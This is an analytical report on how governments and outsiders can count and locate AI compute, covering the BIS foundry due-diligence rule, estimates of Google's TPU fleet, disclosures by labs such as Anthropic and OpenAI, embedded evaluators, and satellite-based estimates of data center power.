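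Custom chips do remove some oversight by Nvidia, which cut off Megaspeed long before BIS blacklisted it. Broadcom or TSMC could in principle refuse to supply Google, but neither has much reason to ask what Google does with its chips, and both would lose a huge customer. Nvidia also offers software that can estimate where a customer's chips are. Google can track the TPUs in its own data centers without involving an outside chip company.

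Broadcom's record is the easiest to lose, because a company with enough engineers could do the whole design itself and order directly from TSMC. To avoid leaving a record at TSMC, the company would have to build its own advanced chip factory or switch to one of TSMC's few rivals, which would keep its own records.

The main limit on this kind of checking is that most of the records are abroad. Broadcom is American, but TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three memory makers are South Korean. The United States needs either help from the Taiwanese and South Korean governments or a way to make foreign factories report to it.

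### How the United States uses foundries as a checkpoint

It can already do that through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. The rule came out in January 2025, a day after the AI Diffusion Rule, and unlike the Diffusion Rule, it stayed in place after the change of administration.

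The rule deals with customers who order AI chips but describe them as weaker chips. Foundries couldn't easily catch these customers, partly because a contract might forbid a foundry from examining a customer's design. BIS therefore presumes that any logic chip made with an advanced process is a restricted AI chip for data centers, unless someone shows otherwise.

JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* sets out three ways to do so. A designer that BIS has approved or authorized can attest that the chip falls below the performance limit. Otherwise, the foundry can package the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and verify the number of transistors. An approved packaging company can also verify the number. BIS initially approved 24 of these companies.

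To estimate the number of transistors in a processor, the foundry calculates

transistors = density of the manufacturing process × area of the processor.

It then adds up the transistors in all the processors in the finished package, and the total generally has to be below 30 billion. (Packages without high-bandwidth memory have a limit of 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.) Suppose a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimeter. A processor of 250 square millimeters then counts as 25 billion transistors, which is under the limit. If the customer wants two of them in one package, the total is 50 billion, which is over it. For comparison, an H100 has 80 billion.

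The calculation is crude and may overstate the true number considerably, but if the result is under the limit, the true number is too. The foundry knows the density of its own process and can measure the processor, so the customer can't get around the check with a false data sheet. If the result is borderline, the foundry can use design software for a more exact count.

A TPU is clearly an AI chip whatever its transistor count, and the export rules mention TPUs by name. For overseeing Google, the rule's reporting duty would be more useful than counting transistors. Every quarter, foundries must tell BIS how many restricted AI chips they sold to each "authorized" designer, along with the product names. BIS made the foundries responsible for reporting because only a few of them can make such chips, far fewer than the number of designers.

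But authorized designers are mostly companies that BIS hasn't fully vetted. Foundries don't have to report on "approved" designers, and the original list of 33 approved companies includes Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. BIS could therefore receive an exact count of the AI chips TSMC made for a Taiwanese startup, but not of the TPUs it made for Google. Under the rule's original timetable, the reports on authorized designers should now cover very few companies, because since April 2026 a designer can be authorized only for 180 days after it applies for approval.

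BIS has reserved the power to impose reporting requirements on approved designers that present national security or foreign policy concerns. To use that power on Google, it would have to argue that the size of Google's chip orders is such a concern. Because this is an export rule, that argument would be easier to make for chips bound for Malaysia than for Nebraska.

The November 2026 rule on remote access also changed the foundry rule. It removed both transistor-counting options for designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, other countries of concern, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers can now overcome the presumption only by getting approved or authorized status. A company with a Chinese parent isn't eligible for either, so a foundry would need a license to supply it. According to the South Korean newspaper etnews (2026),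 the aim is to stop Chinese-owned front companies from dividing an AI chip into parts with few enough transistors and having Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says that the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies trying to use advanced factories in third countries. The change also makes things harder for honest designers in Singapore or Malaysia. Etnews reports that small designers without approved status had been the main users of the transistor-counting options, and that Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies could lose some business. Google and Amazon are unaffected because the narrower options apply only to chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized, as Morrison Foerster explains.

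So BIS can get figures from overseas factories, but it has mostly used that power on companies it doesn't trust. To find out how many TPUs Google receives, it would have to widen an existing report rather than create a new kind of inspection.

### Why outsiders struggle to count TPUs

Estimating chip numbers from sales is harder for TPUs than for Nvidia's chips. Google has no price list for the TPUs it supplies to itself and earns no revenue from supplying them. Its payments for them appear as revenue in Broadcom's accounts, which Epoch AI uses to infer that Google spent about $12 billion to $13 billion on TPU chips in 2025.

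Dividing that by about 2 million chips gives $6,000 to $6,500 each, roughly a fifth of the 2025 price of an H100. At $6,250 each, Anthropic's $21 billion of TPU orders would buy about 3.4 million chips. Each chip and its supporting equipment draws about 1,700 watts, so together they would need 5.7 gigawatts, but Broadcom's chief executive spoke of only 1 gigawatt for Anthropic in 2026. If the $21 billion covers just the 600,000 or so chips that fit into 1 gigawatt, Anthropic is paying about $35,000 for each. Much of the difference is probably because Anthropic is ordering complete systems with the newest chips. Without the power figure, an analyst using the lower price could have overestimated the number of chips more than fivefold.

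Broadcom's accounts will also become less useful for estimating Google's purchases, because they already include revenue from TPUs for Anthropic and will next include revenue from OpenAI's chip. Unless Broadcom reports each customer separately, analysts will have to guess how to divide the total.

Even an exact chip count would be hard to convert into H100e, because outsiders don't know the mix of models. Google took delivery of about 4 million TPUs in 2024 and 2025, but all its TPUs, including older ones, came to only about 3.75 million H100e. The average TPU therefore counted as less than one H100, while a TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. If the 4 million TPUs forecast for 2026 were all TPUv7s, they would add about 9.2 million H100e, but including older models would lower that total a lot.

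Epoch AI also considers the conversion most accurate for training, where speed usually matters more than memory bandwidth. Two fleets with the same number of H100e could do considerably different amounts of useful work when running finished models.

An agency that could demand records would avoid most of these problems. It could ask Broadcom how many chips of each model it shipped to each customer, which Broadcom must know to bill them.

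### Safeguards would need each designer's agreement

TSMC can count the TPUs it makes, but it can't add a location check or a compute meter to them because it manufactures the customer's design. Anyone who wants safeguards inside the chips must persuade or compel the designers. At the end of 2025, Nvidia had designed about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, so its agreement alone would have covered most of it. Adding Google would have raised the share to roughly 85%, and adding Amazon as well would have raised it to about 90%.

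That is still a short list, but the companies on it have different interests. A safeguard in an Nvidia chip mostly monitors Nvidia's customers, whereas one in a TPU would largely monitor Google itself. If only Nvidia had to include a safeguard, a hyperscaler that disliked being monitored would have another reason to design its own chips.

Each designer would also have to do much of the engineering separately, because a safeguard built for an H100 wouldn't work on a TPU without changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full metering on their chips, and that those chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. A designer that joined late would delay full coverage by about as long as it had waited.

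A law could require every designer to take part, and Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all American companies. The Chip Security Act would presumably apply to TPUs that Google sends abroad, since they fall under the same export category as Nvidia's chips. But it would not apply to TPUs in American data centers.

### When custom chips go on sale

Google is making its chips less exclusive. In July 2026, Ghoshal's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* reported that Google had begun selling TPUs as hardware, although it still kept most of them for itself. TPUs now also run in Meta's data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Under two October deals that Parekh describes, OpenAI plans to buy TPUs and Oracle will offer them on its own cloud from 2027. Amazon is also making its chips less exclusive, according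 to クラウド Watch's *GoogleとAWSがカスタムAIチップの提供を拡大 NVIDIA一強は崩れるか* (2026).

These deals restore the arm's-length sale. If Google sells TPUs to Oracle, both companies have records of the sale that an official can compare. Google would then have a customer list that a government could ask for, much as Nvidia does, and the list would include some of Google's rivals in AI.

But TSMC's records become less informative as Google sells more TPUs. A TPU leaving the factory could now go to Google, Meta, Oracle or Anthropic, so an official would need the sales records as well. Epoch AI expects Anthropic alone to take 10% to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026 if current forecasts hold.

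Ownership also becomes harder to establish. Parekh reports that Anthropic's filing to go public lists $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom. That is about $32 billion a year, two and a half times what Google spent on TPU chips in 2025, though the leases are for whole systems. If they cover the chips in what Broadcom had earlier described as purchase orders, Anthropic may control an enormous fleet without owning it. A lease can help officials because the owner has good reason to keep track of equipment it expects to get back, but officials would first have to find the owner. Epoch AI links the order to a data center the neocloud Fluidstack is developing with Anthropic, and says its ownership structure "appears complicated".

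If Google sells TPUs to many smaller companies, the chips could also enter the long chains of resellers through which Nvidia's chips have been diverted. TPUs may be less attractive to smugglers, at least for now. Google sells a TPU as part of a system with its own networking and software, as its cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, explains in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). A buyer in Shenzhen who obtained a few loose TPUs would probably find them much harder to use than the same number of H100s.

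So far, the public has learned little from external sales about how many TPUs there are. Google called TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to its cloud growth in the third quarter but gave no amount. In September, Kurian said Google's TPU sales business was twice the size of its nearest hyperscale rival's, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026). Without a figure for either company, the public can't use that comparison to work out how many chips Google has sold.

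### What governments lose, and what only the public loses

No current American rule requires Nvidia to report how many chips it delivers to Microsoft in the United States, so Google doesn't avoid any routine report by using TPUs instead of Nvidia's chips. A government could get a count of Microsoft's or Google's chips by demanding one, and it could check Google's count against the records of at least three other companies.

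Governments do lose an independent chip designer that could refuse to sell to Google or could build in a safeguard that Google doesn't want. This loss is fairly small at present, since Nvidia would be very unlikely to refuse to supply a hyperscaler without a government order. It would matter much more if officials came to rely on safeguards in the chips.

The public loses more, because it depends on what companies choose to publish. Epoch AI's estimate of Google's whole fleet has an error range about 1.6 million H100e wide, enough compute for nearly 50 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each. Some of that uncertainty comes from Google's Nvidia chips, but officials could remove most of the uncertainty about its TPUs by reading Broadcom's invoices.

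## How much can outsiders learn about what an integrated firm does with its own chips?

An official could learn from Broadcom's invoices how many TPUs Google has received, but not how many of them Google gives to DeepMind. An independent lab that needs more chips signs a contract with another company, but when DeepMind needs more, Google's managers decide how many to take from advertising, search or cloud customers, and they don't have to tell anyone outside Google.

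### What a rental leaves behind

In May 2026 Anthropic had not published any accounts, but SpaceX had publicly disclosed the terms of Anthropic's deal for its Colossus chips in a filing for a stock market listing. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* argues that the filings of Anthropic's suppliers and shareholders showed "much of the picture" before Anthropic's own filing became public.

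Other companies' filings can help even when they don't name the customer. Nvidia's annual report mentions "one AI research and deployment company" that buys a lot of cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, so Epoch AI concludes that Nvidia very likely meant OpenAI. In the first quarter of 2026, two customers accounted for 45% and 20% of CoreWeave's $2 billion in revenue, and no other customer accounted for more than 10%. If those two were Microsoft and OpenAI, as Epoch AI thinks, Meta was renting from CoreWeave at a rate of at most $800 million a year.

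When a lab rents chips from a provider, the rental produces invoices, and either company may have to disclose it to investors. Employees at both companies know about the rental and might leak it, and a government can question the provider as well as the lab.

Suppose instead that Google moved 280,000 H100e, about the size of Colossus 1, from its advertising systems to DeepMind. That is about 8% of the chips Google had running at the end of 2025, and enough for eight simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 operations each. Google would send no invoice, and its published accounts would hardly change, because consolidated accounts leave out dealings between a company's own divisions. Google would still have a record of a manager approving the move, and logs from the software that assigns jobs to chips. A government could demand those records and an employee could leak them, but no other company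 would have its own records to check them against.

What a second company knows doesn't always become public. Forkast describes a compute deal with an unnamed lab that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Anthropic declined to comment, and Reuters could confirm the deal but not the customer. A government could still ask the supplier who the customer was.

### How well do outsiders know each lab's compute?

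Epoch AI's error ranges give a rough measure of how much outsiders know about each lab. Dividing the top of a range by the bottom makes labs of different sizes comparable, and a higher ratio means outsiders know less. The table uses end-of-2025 figures from the Epoch AI post that launched the estimates.

| Lab | Top ÷ bottom of range (thousand H100e) | Where its chips come from |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1,638 ÷ 606 = 2.7 | A parent company that also runs social networks |
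| Google DeepMind | 2,549 ÷ 1,008 = 2.5 | A parent company that also runs search, advertising and a cloud |
| Anthropic | 1,717 ÷ 842 = 2.0 | Cloud companies |
| OpenAI | 2,185 ÷ 1,251 = 1.7 | Cloud companies |
| SpaceXAI | 700 ÷ 551 = 1.3 | Mostly data centers that its own company built |

SpaceXAI is the easiest lab to estimate even though it owns its chips, which shows that ownership alone does not hide how a company uses them. At the end of 2025 nearly all its chips were at two campuses near Memphis, and their only known use was for its own models. Epoch AI therefore had little left to guess once it had estimated how many chips were running there.

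Epoch AI also has to guess how Google and Meta divide their chips. It estimates that DeepMind gets between 32% and 67% of Google's running chips, and that Meta's lab gets between 33% and 81% of Meta's.

It is possible to work out how much of DeepMind's 2.5 comes from that guess. Epoch AI's range for Google's running chips is 2.62 million to 4.55 million H100e, a ratio of 1.74. The range for DeepMind's share has a ratio of 67 ÷ 32, or 2.09. The two ratios don't simply multiply, because independent errors seldom reach their extremes together. They combine roughly as

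ln R = √((ln R₁)² + (ln R₂)²),

where R₁ and R₂ are the separate ratios and R is the combined one. With 1.74 and 2.09, R comes to 2.5, as in the table.

If Google published DeepMind's exact share, only the first ratio would remain, and outsiders would know DeepMind's compute about as well as they know OpenAI's. The same is roughly true of Meta, whose running chips also have a ratio of about 1.7. If Google instead published its exact number of running chips but not DeepMind's share, DeepMind's ratio would fall only to 2.1. Mixing several uses in one fleet therefore seems to hide more than owning the fleet does.

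But part of the difference between the labs comes from what they chose to disclose. OpenAI published its power capacity, and SpaceX has given specific figures for its sites. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute from its reported cloud bill instead of its power capacity, the range was 1.14 million to 2.41 million H100e, a ratio of 2.1. Without the power figure, OpenAI's compute would be about as hard to estimate as Anthropic's, and only somewhat easier than DeepMind's.

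Even a vague disclosure helps outsiders narrow their estimates. Google said that its cloud business gets about half of the company's machine-learning compute, but the statement covered 2025 and not 2024. Epoch AI's range for DeepMind's share in 2024 is 25% to 75%, so the high end is 3 times the low end, compared with 2.1 times for 2025.

The ranges for these shares are also based on judgment rather than measurement. Epoch AI calls its range for Meta "vibe-sy", and another analyst might reasonably choose a different one. Five labs are too few to separate the effects of ownership, disclosure and mixed use with any confidence.

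SpaceX's fleet has since become more mixed because the company now rents chips to other labs. Epoch AI can partly adjust for this. It subtracts Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents, from SpaceX's 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, leaving about 1.1 million for SpaceX's own lab. Epoch AI is less sure how much of Colossus 2 Anthropic is using. This calculation is possible only because Anthropic rents the chips under a contract, whereas Google's advertising department can use Google's chips without one.

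### What do companies publish?

Securities law makes listed companies disclose large obligations and risks, but not how they divide their chips among their own teams. An independent lab that goes public therefore has to reveal more about its compute than a lab inside a larger company.

Anthropic's IPO filing, released in October 2026, shows that it spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). An outsider can convert that into a rough number of chips. At $2 an hour per H100e, $5.6 billion would rent about 1.3 million H100e for the quarter. At $1.30, close to the price Epoch AI assumes for Meta's large 2025 contracts, it would rent about 2 million. The range is wide, but Anthropic can face legal liability if the dollar figure is false.

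EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amended version of the filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, about three times what Anthropic would spend on compute in a year at its second-quarter rate. Its fleet will therefore probably keep growing quickly.

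A reader has to check a firm's lease commitments as well as its capital spending, though. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, which alone would suggest it had hardly any hardware, but by June 30 it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started yet. The capacity is on other companies' balance sheets, as Global Data Center Hub (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*.

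Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes nothing so specific about DeepMind. The closest figure is $16.8 billion in 2025 for "Alphabet-level activities", which are mostly shared AI research but include philanthropy and legal costs. The figure also includes salaries and data, and Alphabet has not published the fraction that went to compute. Epoch AI calculates that if half the money went to compute, at Google's low costs, DeepMind's research alone would have used more than 1 million H100e, though it thinks this may be too high. If a quarter did, the number would be half that.

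Executives' remarks can also be less informative than they seem. Google hasn't made clear whether its half-and-half split refers to power, money or operations. The cloud half also includes business customers' use of DeepMind's Gemini models. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training takes about 40% of all Google's compute. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with the split, because running Gemini for consumers also takes compute, which would leave little for search and advertising.

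Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, not to generative AI. This does little to limit how much its AI lab could have received. For example, if 70% of the spending was for AI, and the core business took 51% of the total, including the 30% that was not for AI, then only 21% of the total went to AI for the core business. The other 49% could have gone to generative AI, which would be 70% of Meta's AI spending.

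OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has directly disclosed its power capacity over several years. Even this disclosure is somewhat ambiguous, since OpenAI didn't say whether the capacity includes cooling and other overhead. If it does, Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute would be up to about 30% smaller.

System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, mostly cover abilities and safety tests. In its 2023 GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it was withholding details of the hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Google's model cards for Gemini have named TPUs as the training hardware without giving a number. Meta disclosed more about Llama 3, saying it trained the largest version on 16,000 H100s. But a figure for one training run doesn't show how the company used its other chips.

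### Who owns the data center on paper?

An outsider who looks up the legal owner of a data center may find a little-known company that doesn't decide what runs there. In October 2025, Meta announced that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, would own 80% of a joint venture for its Hyperion site in Louisiana. Meta kept 20% and agreed to lease the buildings from the venture.

Companies can finance computing equipment in a similar way. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported plan to raise about $35.5 billion for Anthropic's compute through three classes of notes, apparently to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet. Broadcom would back the senior notes by guaranteeing some of the equipment's remaining value. In such a deal, a company created for the transaction typically holds the equipment, investors hold that company's debt, and the lab pays it rent.

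These structures make it harder for the public to find out who controls the chips. But they can make it easier for a government, because lenders want to know what equipment secures their loan and who is paying for it, and an investigator could ask them for documents that show this. When a hyperscaler buys chips with its own cash, there are no such lenders to ask.

Developers also often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before negotiating over land, water or tax breaks. In 2021, the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop The Oregonian from obtaining figures on Google's water use. The city gave up the case in December 2022, and the figures showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water. City officials already had the information that residents lacked, and a confidentiality agreement generally doesn't protect records from a subpoena.

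Water and power records may not identify a data center's tenant. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it, because some rental arrangements are secret.

### Hidden from the public, rivals or the government?

Renting can hide a lab's compute from the public but reveal it to competitors. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its compute and compete with it, may "gain insight" into how much it needs. DeepMind avoids this problem because it uses its parent's chips.

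Anthropic is trying to depend less on these rivals through a plan called Anthropic Direct. Other companies will find the land and power and manage the data centers, and Anthropic will lease the compute from them for $125.2 billion over five years. If this works, its competitors should learn less about its computing, but a government will still be able to question the companies that lease it the compute.

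| Information | The public | Rivals | A government that demands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic spends on compute | In its filing | In its filing | In its filing |
| How many chips Anthropic rents from Google | Rough estimates | Google knows | Available from both companies |
| How many chips Google owns | An estimate with a ratio of 1.4 | Probably little more than the public | Available from Google and its suppliers |
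| DeepMind's share of Google's running chips | A guess between 32% and 67% | Probably little more than the public | Available only from Google |

A government could get a much better answer than Epoch AI can about how DeepMind uses chips, because Google would risk prosecution if it lied to the government. But current American rules don't routinely require Google to provide this information, and officials who doubted what Google told them would have to examine its own logs.

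### What can evaluators inside the labs see?

Some labs have started to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, much the same access as its own staff. They have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish, and says evaluators will get deep access to such information instead.

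METR used its access to study how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found especially informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they mostly can't see.

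METR reaches its own conclusions about what Anthropic tells it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR has probably seen at least some information about how Anthropic divides its compute, because it would be hard to judge how fast research is speeding up without knowing how many chips the researchers use. It doesn't seem to be public whether METR has seen a complete breakdown.

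In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and it is unclear whether any scope includes compute allocation. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. Google and Meta, whose labs' compute is the hardest to estimate from outside, don't seem to have announced anything similar.

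*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Bank examiners, whom Anthropic's chief executive cites as a precedent, have legal powers that a bank can't take away. Relying on access that can be withdrawn is a serious weakness for checking compute, because a company could end the access just before moving its chips to something it wanted to hide. But METR would presumably tell the public that it had lost access, which might be enough to prompt an official investigation.

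Companies could also publish the breakdown themselves. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the chip-hours of every job, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals. In their example, 64% of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% to serving customers, 4% to safeguards, 4% to other research and 2% to customer use that feeds back into training, while 7% sits idle. The company would also describe a random sample of the projects it classified as other research, so that readers could judge whether it had classified them honestly.

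Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think stricter audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a lab's total compute, a lab with 1.5 million H100e could still misreport the use of 90,000, nearly enough for three 90-day runs of 10^26 operations each. Even so, the public would know far more about DeepMind than it does now. Rivals would also learn how much compute each lab uses for research, which is probably why labs keep such figures secret. A regulator could avoid that by collecting the same breakdown in confidence.

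## Can outsiders find and measure an AI data center?

Outsiders can measure an AI data center much more accurately than they can find out what its owner does inside it. A large site can cover as much ground as a hundred football fields, uses as much electricity as a city and usually takes more than a year to build, and anyone can buy satellite pictures of it. A company can't hide a site by designing its own chips, because TPUs give off heat just as Nvidia chips do, so the site still needs cooling equipment that outsiders can see.

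Epoch AI keeps the main public database of these sites. The database covered 13 American data centers when it opened in November 2025, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025). It now covers 99 sites, most of them in the United States, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power (the electricity their computers can draw).

### Finding the site

Researchers usually start with a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI searched satellite images of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land. It recognized the buildings there because they matched an Amazon data center in Indiana. Researchers also find sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they found an Amazon site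 and a Microsoft site.

The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images in which each pixel covers about ten meters. These show a cleared field or a new roof, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires paid images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $3,000 each, monthly images of all 99 sites would cost about $3.6 million a year, which is expensive for a nonprofit but not for a government.

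Satellite pictures are less useful for finding a site that nobody has mentioned. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a data hall can look so much like other large buildings that an analyst can't pick it out without knowing roughly where to look. Epoch AI's search in Mississippi mostly supports this, since the researchers already knew which county to search.

Permit documents can include a data center's exact address, its owner's name, the number of planned buildings and blueprints. American builders normally need local permits for construction, water and air pollution, and many local governments put the documents online. The air permit application for the first two buildings at the Stargate campus in Abilene, for example, contained blueprints.

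Building a data center from scratch gives outsiders plenty of warning. Workers began clearing land at Abilene in May 2024, and the first building was fully running about 16 months later. xAI gave much less warning in Memphis because it put Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux factory and had no land to clear. Epoch AI dates the first work there to April 2024 and the first 25,000 H100 equivalents to August.

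### Recognizing a data center from above

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. The first is cooling equipment, rectangular units with fans on top that sit on the roof or beside the building. The second is backup generators, which look like rows of shipping containers along the walls and have no fans. The third is a substation, usually nearby, where power from the grid comes in. In the United States the substation is an open gray lot with transformers and cables, but in China and the United Arab Emirates it may be indoors. A building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

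Researchers then have to decide whether the site is running. In September 2025, the first building at Abilene had many cars parked neatly outside, while the second still had trucks and construction equipment around it. Epoch AI concluded that only the first was fully running. The vehicles alone might be weak evidence, but the researchers also had an announcement from Crusoe and, for the second building, a state filing with the expected completion date of its data halls.

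### From cooling units to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. The cooling equipment therefore limits how much power the computers can draw, and outsiders can count it. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how cooling capacity depends on features such as the number and diameter of the fans. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

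The cooling overhead is slightly more than one, because power supplies and lighting also produce heat that the cooling equipment must remove. To estimate the whole facility's power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by another ratio, peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). It normally assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else.

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the first step. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit document lists the capacity in different terms, as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, 3 gallons per minute equals one cooling tower ton, which removes 4,396 watts of heat. So

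144,480 / 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 megawatts.

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but both describe how much heat the towers can remove, not how much power the computers use. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building's IT power at just 79 megawatts. Even if the cooling overhead were as high as 1.2, the towers could support about 175 megawatts. Anyone who relied on the towers alone would therefore have overestimated the building's IT power by a factor of two or more. Google may have installed far more cooling than the building now needs.

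The next step is from power to chips:

number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead).

The server overhead covers the other parts of a server, such as memory and ordinary processors, and the IT overhead covers the rest of the computing equipment. For Nvidia's GB200 systems, the product of the two is about 1.74. The last step is to convert the chips to H100e.

Colossus 2 is a good test of the whole calculation because its owner later published the actual figure. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counts 121 chillers there in September 2025, enough to cool about 200 megawatts. If all of this is IT power and every chip is a GB200 processor, which Nvidia rates at up to 1,200 watts, then each chip needs 1,200 × 1.74, or 2,088 watts, and the site can run about 96,000 of them. Each does about 2.5 times the work of an H100, for a total of roughly 242,000 H100e.

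SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing said the first group of chips at the site was about 110,000 GB200s, or 278,000 H100 equivalents. The estimate from the chillers was about 13% too low. SemiAnalysis came closer, with an estimate of roughly 110,000 chips for the same 200 megawatts of cooling, according to The Decoder. An official could make either estimate without asking xAI anything, but would need to know which chip the company had bought.

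### How far off can the estimates be?

Epoch AI says its estimate of a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A site listed at 100 megawatts therefore probably has between 71 and 140.

When Epoch AI compared its cooling model with other evidence, such as known numbers of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. But Epoch AI had tuned the model using some of the same values, so it will probably be less accurate at new sites. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs it.

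Using several kinds of evidence helps a lot. Epoch AI has six sources for the total power of each building at Abilene, including direct reports and estimates from the cooling equipment and the chips. The figures range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. It puts the IT power at 103 megawatts per building. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that six buildings had 618 megawatts, exactly six times that figure. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Crusoe had already reported the 103-megawatt figure, and two companies working on the same project would be expected to agree.

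The total for the Abilene campus is less certain than the power of each building. A quarter of its 1,019,000 H100e is in the last two buildings. Epoch AI estimates that they opened around November 1, 2026, because an earlier building took about seven months from a similar stage of construction. In September, Oracle gave no opening date for them. If they opened later than estimated, the campus had only 764,000 H100e in the meantime.

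The cooling model can fail badly, as it did at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Epoch AI mistook the equipment beside one building for evaporative cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts. The researchers could see that this was unrealistic for a building of that size, though an error of 50% would have been much harder to notice. They later learned that the equipment consisted of air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for the same fan area. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building's IT power at 369 megawatts, about a quarter of the original result.

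Forecasts for the site have also changed. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that it would use 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027, when its fourth building would open. Epoch AI now expects 11 buildings by mid-2028 with 2.26 gigawatts of IT power, or about 2.7 gigawatts in total if peak PUE is 1.2. The forecast changed partly because Microsoft changed its plans. A satellite image from May 2026 showed that workers had regraded part of the site for a new nine-building design. Outsiders can see such a change within months, but they can't predict it.

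Estimating compute is harder than estimating power because the researchers usually have to guess which chips are inside, based on what the owner was acquiring about a quarter before the building opened. This works well enough for a company that buys mostly one Nvidia model at a time. Google runs several generations of TPU, so the estimate depends heavily on which ones the researchers assume. The table compares Omaha with two other sites, from Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* and Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)*.

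| Google site | IT power | Estimated compute | TPUs assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papillion, Nebraska | 237 MW | 101,000 H100e | v4, v5e, v5p |
| Omaha, Nebraska | 237 MW | 199,000 H100e | v5e, v5p, v6e, v7 |
| Council Bluffs (East), Iowa | 237 MW | 339,000 H100e | v5e, v5p, v6e, v7 |

All three sites have the same estimated power, but the last has more than three times the compute of the first.

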